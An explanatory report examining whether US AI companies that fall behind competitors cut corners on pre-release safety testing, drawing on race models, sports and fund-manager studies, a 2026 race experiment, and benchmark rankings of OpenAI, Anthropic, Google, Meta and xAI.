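# Whether US AI companies that fall behind take more risks with safety

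## The claim being tested and how AI models are released

A small number of developers make large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they compete for the most capable model and the most users. Each developer also has to decide how much to check a new model before releasing it to the public, and checking takes time. A common claim is that a developer that has fallen behind will check less. The argument is that it has less to lose and more to gain from haste, so it accepts more risk. The same claim is common in writing about countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) relays a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

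Suppose a leading company could spend four more weeks testing a model. It would probably still be in front afterward, and it has paying customers and a reputation that a harmful launch would put at risk. If a company in second place waits four weeks, more users settle on a rival's product. Ice hockey coaches reason similarly when they pull the goalkeeper late in a game they are losing by one goal. The empty net makes it far more likely that they concede another, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. The analogy is imperfect because a company can trail in AI and still have an enormous business to lose, as Google did in 2023.

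The claim that US AI companies take more risks with safety when they fall behind holds only if trailing companies are less careful than leading ones, or less careful than they were before they fell behind. People often confuse it with the claim that competition makes every developer less careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes how competition would do that. When one developer announces a breakthrough, the others hurry out releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations, and when one company tests less, the rest feel pressure to match it. That pressure would act on leaders too. Theory and laboratory work leave room for doubt about the claim about falling behind. In the formal model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state cuts corners when the rivalry is bitter and the gap small, but not when it is far behind. In Fernández Domingos and Han's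 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose "Unsafe" more often after falling behind, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, done after the data had failed to support the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance.

The question matters for policy because the United States is deliberately holding China back by restricting sales of advanced AI chips. China's best models trail the American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which names the chip controls as one cause and a shortage of capital as another. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add restrictions on sales to third-party data centers abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These controls are meant to widen the capability gap,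 the distance in months or benchmark points between China's best model and America's, although AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* points out that Chinese developers have built highly competitive models despite them. If falling further behind leads to recklessness, a policy adopted for American security could make Chinese AI less safe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes close to the opposite view. It calls for tighter controls and a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip prudent checks. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the answer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, replying in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer.

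Chinese developers' behavior is a poor test of the claim because they have trailed the whole time, so there is no period when they led to compare with. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, which fits the claim. But Chinese developers also work under a different government and with fewer chips, and either of those could explain why so few published results just as well as being behind does.

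### Why US companies serve as a test

American companies offer more to compare. A company can trail by having a weaker best model or a less used product, and several have done so at known dates. Google trailed in product use in early 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. xAI entered the field that year with a model weaker than the leaders' best. Meta's best model was clearly behind by the spring of 2025. Google later caught up in model quality, which allows a reversal test. If being behind made Google hasty, it should have become more careful again once it caught up. These companies all operate under the same legal system, and their launches can be compared using dates, test results and press reports.

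Five companies matter most:

- OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, whose launch in November 2022 set off the present competition.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, makes the Claude models.
- Google develops the Gemini models in its Google DeepMind unit and can put them in front of billions of people through Search and Android.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, became known in AI for its Llama models, which outsiders could download and run themselves.
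- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok and offers it inside his social network X.

Comparing these companies is a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher determine who is exposed to the cause. In a controlled experiment, a researcher would choose at random which companies fall behind, and with enough companies the two groups would be alike in other respects. xAI was behind, but it was also new, and its owner held strong views about how freely a chatbot should speak. Meta was behind and had also committed itself to giving its models away. Each of these differences is a confound, another cause that varies with the one being tested and could produce the same pattern. Timing is also a confound, since customers and governments expected much less of a launch in 2023 than of one in 2026. Five companies are also a very small sample, especially because they watch and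 copy one another.

### From finished training to public access

Release caution means the testing, safeguards, access limits and disclosure a company applies before and at a launch. Practice varies and the steps overlap, but the usual order is roughly as follows.

After training on huge amounts of text, a model is capable, but it will continue a recipe for a nerve agent as readily as one for a cake. The company then gives it safety training, in which the model answers many prompts, people or other models grade the answers, and further training shifts the model towards answers that get good grades, including refusals of dangerous requests. Many companies also add separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. A company in a hurry can run fewer rounds of safety training, or launch with known failures and plan to fix them later.

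Pre-release safety testing then looks for what the training missed. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, often by searching for a jailbreak, an input that bypasses the model's safeguards. When they find one, the company repairs the weakness and the red team tries again. Testers given another week will usually find something else, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Outsiders seldom learn how that decision was made, so red-teaming is one of the easiest places for a company to save time unnoticed.

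Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, even if it would normally refuse. Testers may use a version without trained refusals, since a refusal can hide an ability. The larger developers have each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework may, for example, require stronger protection against theft of the model once its test scores pass a certain level. Good tests are slow, because a model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools or instructions. A company can save time by giving the model fewer attempts, by testing an unfinished version while training continues, or by arguing that the new model is similar enough to the last one that the old results still apply.

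Some companies also let outsiders test a model before launch, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Such testing is voluntary in the United States. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, so outsiders could not check whether a launch followed the framework. Governments can also delay outside testing. In September the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, as Stan (2026) described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A company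 short of time can give outside testers a few days when they need weeks, or leave them out.

Executives decide whether to launch after seeing the test results. They may delay the model, as Anthropic did on November 30, 2026, when it postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay again if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. A company can also set the launch date first and fit the tests into whatever time remains.

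Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety concerns affect the race between the two countries too little to matter, so little that it is unclear whether they hurt or help. If that is right, a trailing developer gains little by cutting corners, and the claim is much weaker. But a six-week delay is not trivial when Brookings puts a whole country's lag at several months or more, and the gaps between American companies can be even smaller.

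At or after launch, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety tests and known risks (some companies call it a model card). It can run from a few pages to hundreds. Writing it need not delay the launch, since the company can publish it later. The documentation lag is the number of days between the model's public availability and the publication of its system card. A late or sparse card saves work for the people who ran the tests, but it also deprives outsiders of evidence when they most need it, in the first days of public use.

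The last choice is who gets the model. Under staged access, a company releases the model to a small group first and watches for problems before giving it to more people. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, only to selected partners. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A slow rollout may therefore reflect a government request rather than the company's own caution. Skipping the stages is the quickest way to gain users, but the public may then find faults before the company does.

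When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and the company cannot undo the release. If users discover a jailbreak in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can often block it for everyone within days. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards and keep the altered version. The company therefore has to do any testing before release, and cutting that testing by a week may do more harm than it would for a model the company can still fix.

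### Shorter tests, lower standards, less disclosure

Critics who accuse a company of rushing out a model may mean that it shortened testing, lowered its standards or disclosed less. Shorter testing isn't necessarily less thorough, because a company with more staff and better software may do in two weeks what once took it two months. A company can also test for half a year and still lower its standards, either by launching despite serious problems or by rewriting its safety framework so that the same result no longer counts as a problem. Disclosure doesn't necessarily reflect how much testing was done, since a company may test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a polished system card after very little testing.

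Disclosure is far easier to observe from outside than testing or the standard a company sets for release. A missing system card is strong evidence that a company disclosed less but only weak evidence that it tested less, and neither fact shows what test result would have persuaded the company to hold the model back. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* rightly refers to a lack of *documented* safety testing at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which leaves open whether undocumented testing took place.

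## What should be seen if being behind causes risk-taking

In a hypothetical example, three companies compete for a market that is worth V to whichever wins it. Each can release its next model sooner by testing less, but this adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company D. Rushing therefore costs 0.1D on average, and is worthwhile only if it raises the company's chance of winning enough to make up for that cost.

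| Company (all numbers invented) | Chance of winning with normal testing | Chance of winning with haste | Haste pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90% | 93% | D is below 0.3V |
| Close follower | 5% | 25% | D is below 2V |
| Distant follower | 0% | 1% | D is below 0.1V |

Hurrying raises the close follower's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2V, so it would hurry even if an accident cost almost twice as much as the market is worth. If an accident costs half as much as the market is worth, only the close follower hurries. If it costs a fifth as much, the leader hurries too, but the distant follower still tests properly because it has almost no chance of winning either way. Risk-taking is therefore highest when a company is moderately behind.

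The example unrealistically gives every company the same D. A leader probably has more to lose, which would make it more careful than the table implies. A newcomer with no customers may have so little to lose that it gambles even for a 1 percent chance. The closeness of the race also matters, even when no company is behind. If two companies are level at 50 percent and each could reach 70 percent by hurrying, each stands to gain the same 20 points as the close follower, so both will hurry.

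### Models in which rivals respond

In the table, for simplicity, a company's rivals do nothing while it decides. In race models, each competitor chooses how careful to be, taking into account what the others will do. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can do better by changing only its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.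 When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The outcome depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety. With two teams and e at 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. A team with capability 1 chooses 0.5, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weaker team will probably lose, and its carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, so it loses little by choosing less safety. But the stronger team still wins, by a score of 0.5 to 0.2, so the weaker team's low safety does no harm because it never builds its AI.

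If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 0.3 chance of success. Staying behind is also worth 0.3 to the second team, because the leader has a 0.6 chance of success and the second team values that success half as much as its own. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. Halving the lead to 0.15 halves the leader's safety level to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent.

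AI companies can compare one another's released models on public benchmarks, so the version with shared knowledge probably fits them better. In that version the danger comes from a leader with a rival close behind, which lends little support to the claim that trailing companies take more risks. Both versions also leave out the important fact that the companies in third and fourth place release their models too.

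In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, the trailing side can deploy too. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in three steps, and at the third step it becomes safe. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state's utility is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. Because e is below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

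A state that is one step behind can compete only by working at its limit. If it waits and catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful at lower risk. Whether it waits depends on how much it hates to lose multiplied by how well the less advanced technology works. When this product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. In a middle range, the trailing state holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. When the product is high, the trailing state gambles, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares this to the end of a foot race, in which neck-and-neck runners have reason not to cheat, runners far behind give up, and those slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

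The formal result holds for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress, though the researchers' calculations suggest that it extends further. They wrote the model for states, but the main results still held in a version where an accident hurts mainly whoever deployed the technology, which is closer to the position of a company embarrassed by its own chatbot. The model also suggests that a developer may become more cautious once it catches up, even if it is just as willing to gamble, because it knows more and can match its rival at less risk.

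### Crowded races and patient followers

A company may also cut safety because it has many rivals, whether it is ahead of them or behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected harm to them from reaching AGI outweighs the expected benefit. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not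 it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because a firm can then put resources into both speed and safety.

Crowding is hard to separate from falling behind as a possible cause of risk-taking. xAI's entry made the field more crowded in the same year that Google trailed in product use, so if Google became less careful, either could be the reason. If crowding is the cause, OpenAI should have become less careful too.

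Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that additional developers make each one race harder, provided that the industry's total danger does not grow with their number. If each new developer adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The paper's main scenario covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months with three developers racing, and calculates that a rule binding all of them would extend it to 69 months. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. These figures are not forecasts, but they suggest why a leader might think its own restraint futile.

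A company that is behind can also have good reasons to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technologies that each decide whether to launch now or later. A firm that launches alone gets a larger share of the market, which tempts both to launch too early. But a launch reveals whether the technology is safe, and a firm that waits learns this from its rival. When private testing is imprecise, both firms may wait for the other to go first, even though their combined profits would be higher if both launched at once. When private testing is more informative than watching a rival, one firm's launch gives the other more reason to launch at the same time.

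Short testing by a company that is behind is hard to interpret, because the company may have learned from a rival. If a similar chatbot has been in public use for months without serious harm, the second company has better evidence about the dangers than the first one had, so it can reasonably test less without accepting more risk.

Some models cannot count as evidence on this question because their assumptions include the answer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) openly assumes that a follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. That may be sensible for studying agreements between countries, but any extra danger that comes from the follower in the model is partly a result of this assumption.

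### Weightlifters, fund managers and soccer teams

Outside AI, researchers have measured what people do when they fall behind. Weightlifting is unusually well suited to this because athletes announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight gains the athlete more if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail, so the announcement shows how much risk the athlete intends to take, separately from the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. An athlete's rank moved by 6.4 places on average within a single competition, so the researchers could compare the same lifter on the same day in different positions.

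Risk-taking rose from first place to sixth and then fell. Athletes announced at least 1.8 kilograms more when in sixth place than when in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates from the same data also put the peak at sixth place but make it about half as high. Beyond seventeenth place, athletes took no more risk than leaders. Risk-taking also jumped noticeably between third place and fourth, where the medals stop. Lifters therefore seem to respond to what they could still win, as the invented example suggests.

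Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were at least 10 percent more likely to complete a given lift when in sixth place than when in first. They think pressure makes leaders perform worse. If something similar happens in companies, a leader's botched launch may come from strain rather than a decision to take more risk. That is a reason to judge a company's caution by what it did before the launch.

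Studies of other tournaments found a similar pattern. Genakos and Pagliero cite studies by Brown, Harlow and Starks and by Chevalier and Ellison in which mutual funds with poor midyear results made their returns more volatile, and one by Grund and Gürtler in which losing soccer teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. The funds are the closest parallel to AI companies because a fund manager risks other people's money, whereas a lifter who fails harms only their own result. But lifters and fund managers compete until a fixed end point, while AI companies have no such date, and a company that is behind this month can hope to lead with its next model.

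### The 2026 race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment closer to an AI race. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. They took the outline of the game from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay an extra cost and advance more slowly, while unsafe ones run a risk that affects only themselves.

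In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was in front at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

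The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who won after choosing Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

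Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main expectations. The first was that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choices among the gambles did not predict whether they would. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent later, after players had behaved differently than the original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe more often, about 64 percent of the time.

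They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They used regressions, which estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe vary with several factors at once. In a regression that included what the player had done in the first round, the coefficient on the player's lead was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048. Each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. When the regression left out the player's first-round behavior, the coefficient was −0.238 and the p-value was 0.113, above that threshold.

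Even the −0.296 applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For the other situations, the coefficients in the same regression have to be added together:

| What happened in the previous round | Coefficient on each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −0.296 |
| The player chose Safe, the opponent Unsafe | −0.078 |
| The player chose Unsafe, the opponent Safe | +0.170 |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

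After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again than players who were behind. The last three figures are sums without a margin of error, so their exact size means little. But the term that reverses the sign is +0.466 (p = 0.011), and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the −0.296. In the simpler regressions, which give lead a single effect regardless of the previous round, being ahead went with slightly *more* Unsafe play (0.106 and 0.065), although neither figure reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

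The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the regression that gave −0.296, its coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of answering with Unsafe by about 80 percent. This result is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had preregistered for studying risk appetite. There, the coefficients are 0.282 for the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) and −0.286 for the player's lead (p = 0.064), and both narrowly miss significance at the 5 percent level.

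Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers did, partly because Unsafe is faster and so tends to put a player in front. The best argument for the researchers' reading is that people inclined to play Unsafe will often be ahead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Some of their regressions partly correct for this inclination by accounting for first-round choices. But nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as effects of one round on the next. An experiment that gave a randomly chosen player a two-step head start would be a much better test.

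The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe that had nothing to do with catching up. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payment in every round without that risk. A trailing AI company has no such protection, because it will still be blamed if its model helps someone make a weapon or gives a child dangerous advice.

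The data support a weaker claim than the paper's title, which says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. Players who had been safe, and whose opponents had been safe too, may have become less safe when they were behind. There is better evidence that people answer an Unsafe move with one of their own. The researchers' model of the game also favors this second explanation. Two of its four strategies never change, and the other two copy the opponent's last move after the first round. The researchers describe the copying strategies as rough stand-ins for a response to race position, but none of the four depends on who is ahead. The model still roughly reproduces the differences between the three risk groups.

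If companies behave like these players, they are more likely to launch hastily after a rival does, regardless of who is leading. A trailing company might also stay careful as long as the leader does.

### Four predictions about AI companies

If being behind makes AI companies take risks, their records should show it in four ways. Each comparison has to use only one measure of being behind, either model quality or product use.

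1. A company's release caution falls when it drops behind. Comparing a company with its own past keeps its owner and main business roughly constant. The prediction fails if caution was already falling before the company lost its position, and it loses most of its force if the leader's caution fell just as much over the same months.

2. Caution recovers when the company catches up. If it keeps falling, pressure on the whole industry is a likelier cause than the company's position. If caution rises steadily both while the company is behind and after it has caught up, customers and governments may simply have come to expect more.

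3. Trailing companies are less careful than leaders at the same date. Using a single date removes the confound of timing, but not the other differences between companies. Results in the other direction would fit a leader under pressure from a close rival, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, or a follower that waits to learn from the leader's launch, as in that of Choi and colleagues.

4. The effect varies with the size of the capability gap. It should be strongest in a company close enough to win by hurrying and weak in one that has no realistic chance, unless that company also has very little to lose. This prediction is easy to abuse. Anyone can explain away a careful trailing company by declaring it too far behind to bother, or a reckless one by declaring it close, so the size of the gap has to be settled before anyone looks at how careful the company was.

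## How to measure who is behind and how careful a release was

Checking the four predictions requires measuring a company's position at the time of each release and how careful the company was with that release. Position is easier to measure, though published rankings often disagree about who is ahead.

### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it no longer shows which of them is ahead, so two organizations combine scores from many benchmarks into one number.

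Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability, C, to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it.

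The other index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. An average is easier to follow, but changing the tests changes the scale. The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. Regrading can also change scores. A revision in August 2026 raised Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points, although Artificial Analysis found that most models moved by less than one. The ECI is therefore better for comparing companies over several years.

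The two indices can rank the same company quite differently. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model scored 57 points, four more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.6, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2. Google was therefore first on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026 but third on the ECI. On September 4, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, xAI (which it lists as SpaceXAI) and two Chinese companies, but Epoch AI's mid-August scores put Google's best model ahead of Meta's and xAI's.

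Rankings also differed on first place that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis ranking of September 4, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. In version 4.3 of the index, which has one upgraded test and one new one, both models score 53. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on the ECI by 166 to 164. As the title suggests, OpenAI's model is stronger in mathematics and Anthropic's in programming, so the overall order depends on how much weight each subject gets. In November, rankings of the two models' successors differed as well. Claude Fable 5.2 came first in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark.

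Both indices also have the faults of benchmarks. Developers can train for the tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, which would inflate the Llama models' scores. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

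### Preferences, users and revenue

Human preference rankings are not based on fixed tests. On the Arena leaderboard, one of the measures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people type a request, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers would find it hard to prepare a model for these votes as they could for a fixed test, but voters may reward length and charm, and they may prefer a model that complies with a dubious request to one that refuses. To that extent, a model can rank higher because it is less cautious, whereas testing if companies that fall behind take more risks requires separate measures of position and caution. Preferences can also reverse the order of an index. When people rated interactive 3D scenes for Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1271.

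Users and revenue can rank companies differently from model quality. In late 2022 Google had some of the strongest AI research in the world, including its 2017 invention of the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. But it had no public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, so it trailed in product use before anyone could compare models properly. In July 2025 xAI's new Grok 4 was 0.6 points below OpenAI's best model on the ECI and above everything from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* reported that xAI claimed the top score on a very hard exam. But far fewer people used Grok than ChatGPT, so calling xAI a trailing company at that point makes sense only in terms of product use.

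User counts can overstate how many people chose a model, because Google can place one in its search engine and Meta can place one in WhatsApp. Revenue is harder to inflate but difficult to compare across companies. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising and don't need their models to make money soon, while OpenAI and Anthropic do. Outsiders can check benchmark scores, but product use probably matters more for testing whether companies that fall behind rush their releases, since the usual worry is that customers will settle on a rival.

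### Turning points into months

Most people find a gap in months easier to grasp than one in index points. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, the top model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48. Meta's best, Muse Spark 1.2, scores 155.16. The conversion goes like this:

1. The gap is 162.48 − 155.16 = 7.32 points.
2. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the gap is worth 7.32 / 14 = 0.52 years.
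3. Multiplied by 12, that is 6.3 months.

The date when the leaders first reached Meta's level provides a check on the estimated gap. GPT-5.3 Codex passed that level on February 5, 2026, exactly six months before Muse Spark 1.2 came out. The agreement is partly luck, because an earlier OpenAI model fell 0.09 points short of that level on December 11, 2025, and counting from that date would make the gap nearly eight months.

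The margin of error is even larger. Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals of 153.4 to 157.8 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. Meta would be about six weeks behind if the true scores were at the closest ends of these intervals, and more than ten months behind if they were at the farthest ends. The estimate of "about six months" is therefore rough, though both extremes are unlikely.

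A gap in points also represents more time when progress is slower. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so the same gap would have meant more than 14 months. The best score also rises in jumps. Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points behind the best model when Meta released it in April 2025, or ten months behind at the trend rate. But the best score had passed Maverick's level only seven months earlier, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

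### Where the five companies stood

The table shows how far each company was behind the best public model, using the highest score among the models it had released by that date. All rows but the first and last use Epoch AI's scores, which run from 2023 to August 2026. The last row uses the Artificial Analysis index, whose points are not comparable with those in the other rows.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
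|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | No score | No score | No score | No score | Not yet founded |
| July 31, 2023 | Leads | 6.7 behind | 11.5 behind | 12.6 behind | No model yet |
| July 31, 2024 | 1.2 behind | Leads | 2.8 behind | 1.0 behind | No score |
| April 30, 2025 | Leads | 5.3 behind | 2.4 behind | 14.0 behind | 8.0 behind |
| July 31, 2025 | Leads | 4.5 behind | 1.7 behind | 14.5 behind | 0.6 behind |
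| November 30, 2025 | 2.8 behind | 3.1 behind | Leads | 20.0 behind | 6.2 behind |
| August 13, 2026 | 0.8 behind | Leads | 5.4 behind | 7.3 behind | 6.3 behind |
| November 17, 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | Second, about 62 | First | 60 | Below OpenAI | Below OpenAI |

Most of the scores have a margin of error of two or three points, so it makes sense to treat any gap under three points as a tie. The order at the top also differs between Epoch AI's own datasets. Claude Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7 in the data above, but OpenAI's model leads by 161.3 to 161.0 in Epoch AI's dataset on the length of past leads.

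With ties set aside, Google was clearly behind in 2023, roughly level by mid-2024, in the lead or close to it through 2025, and behind again in August 2026. It then recovered quickly. On October 27, 2026, its best model scored 50 in the Artificial Analysis ranking, eight points below the leader, and three weeks later another Google model scored 60. Meta was nearly level with the leaders in the summer of 2024 and far behind by the following spring. Anthropic, which people seldom think of as a trailing company, was clearly behind in model quality on all three dates in 2025, although the last was a borderline case. That makes Anthropic a useful test, because if the claim is right, it should have become less cautious that year.

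Leads have also become short. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year, but the next longest lead lasted little more than three months. A company can easily plan a release while it is behind and launch it while it is ahead, so its position on launch day may have little to do with how much testing it scheduled. Epoch AI also calculated all these scores in 2026, while a manager choosing a launch date in 2023 could only guess who was ahead.

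### Indicators of caution

No index of caution is as well established as the ECI, so researchers have to rely on partial indicators. Seven are useful, but each can be misleading.

Testing time is the most direct measure of the claim, since a company in a hurry would try to save days. Only the company and the testers it hires know the true figure, so outsiders usually depend on leaks. The number of days also doesn't show how many people did the testing. The start date can be disputed too, because some companies test early versions during training and could truthfully report either a short or a long testing period.

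A published list of dangerous-capability tests shows what a company thought worth checking, but few readers can judge from it whether the tests were any good. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after the launch, xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had run "dangerous capability evals" but did not give the results. If he is right, a count of published tests would give xAI zero for work it had done. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, wondered in reply which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, questions that nobody outside xAI could have answered.

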